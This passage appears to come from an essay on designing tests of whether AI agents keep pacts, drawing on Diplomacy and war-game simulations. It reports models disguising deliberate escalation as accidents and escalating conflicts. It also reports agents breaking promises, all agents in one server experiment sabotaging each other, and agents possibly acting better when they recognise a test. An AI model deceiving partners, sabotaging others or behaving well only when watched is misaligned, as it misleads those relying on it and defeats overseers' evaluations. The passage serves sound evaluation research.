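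Tests of pacts could also borrow the accidents in Payne's simulation. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. This happened in 86% of games. Some models recognised that they could pass off a deliberate escalation as an accident. Adding accidents to a test would show whether an agent admits a breach it didn't choose, and whether its partner asks for an explanation before retaliating.

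Earlier simulations also found that models tend to escalate conflicts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which all five models escalated conflicts between imaginary nations, and a 2025 study with similar results for twelve newer models. It argues that no arms control agreement could realistically work between states that let such models make their decisions, because nobody can verify that a model won't escalate catastrophically. That conclusion goes beyond what the experiments tested, because the models had no agreement to keep. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is more relevant to pacts because it includes arms control scenarios.

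### How prompts affect the results

Agents may break promises because their instructions encourage it. Duffy and colleagues' standard instructions told each player to aim for "world domination" and to expand aggressively. After each round of negotiation, the player had to write a summary and say in it whether it intended to keep its agreements, which may have suggested that breaking them was a normal option. It then chose its orders without seeing the full record of the talks, so it might have unknowingly broken a promise that the summary left out.

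The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models played. When the instructions were more aggressive, Mistral Small told its units to hold in 24.1% of its orders, down from 58.9%, and Devstral Small won nine games in ten as France, up from three. Units that move more often have more chances to attack a partner, so the same instructions could easily change how often a model breaks its pacts.

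Payne's models also played the roles of two leaders, one of whom he described as unpredictable. Some models then cited their unpredictability as a reason for what they did. In such cases, it's hard to separate a model's own tendencies from its acting. A test should repeat each situation with neutral, cooperative and competitive instructions. If an agent keeps its promises only when instructed to cooperate, its partner needs to know what its instructions are.

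### How the scoring of promises affects the results

Judging promises in free conversation is hard. Duffy and colleagues checked their method by having three copies of GPT-4o, with different randomness settings, judge the same 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time, but their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.5, which implies they would have agreed about 68% of the time by chance. Since all three were the same model, they could also have made the same mistakes. Comparing their judgements with experienced human players' would have been a stronger check.

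A judge's errors distort the measured breach rate most when breaches are rare. If a judge wrongly marked 10% of kept promises as broken, Gemini's 10.4% breach rate for neutrality could come almost entirely from mistakes. The same errors would have much less effect on the high rates for joint attacks and support.

On a server, testers can avoid most of this problem by giving the agents a pact with terms that can be checked against the activity log, and using a judge only for unusual cases. They should still record informal promises, because an agent may keep every written rule while misleading its partner about matters the rules don't cover.

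### How awareness of being tested affects the results

Agents may behave differently if they know that nothing real is at stake. In Diplomacy, a game where betrayal is allowed, they may break more promises than they would on a real server. In a safety test, they may instead keep their promises to make a good impression.

If an agent breaks 20% of its pacts in real use, but recognises half of all tests and always keeps its word in those, the tests will show a breach rate of 10%. Running more tests won't reveal the error. Anthropic's discussion of the server experiment doesn't cover whether the agents suspected a test, though Mythos 5, the model with the most truces, is also good at recognising artificial records. However, every model began by sabotaging the others, which one wouldn't expect from agents trying to look good. One Mythos Preview agent also hesitated to lock the others out because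 it might harm "real colleagues".

Testers can look for this effect by running the same situation with and without obvious signs that it is artificial. If agents break more pacts without those signs, the original results were too favourable. Operators can also search the logs of real deployments for truces that agents made on their own, then check what each agent did afterwards.
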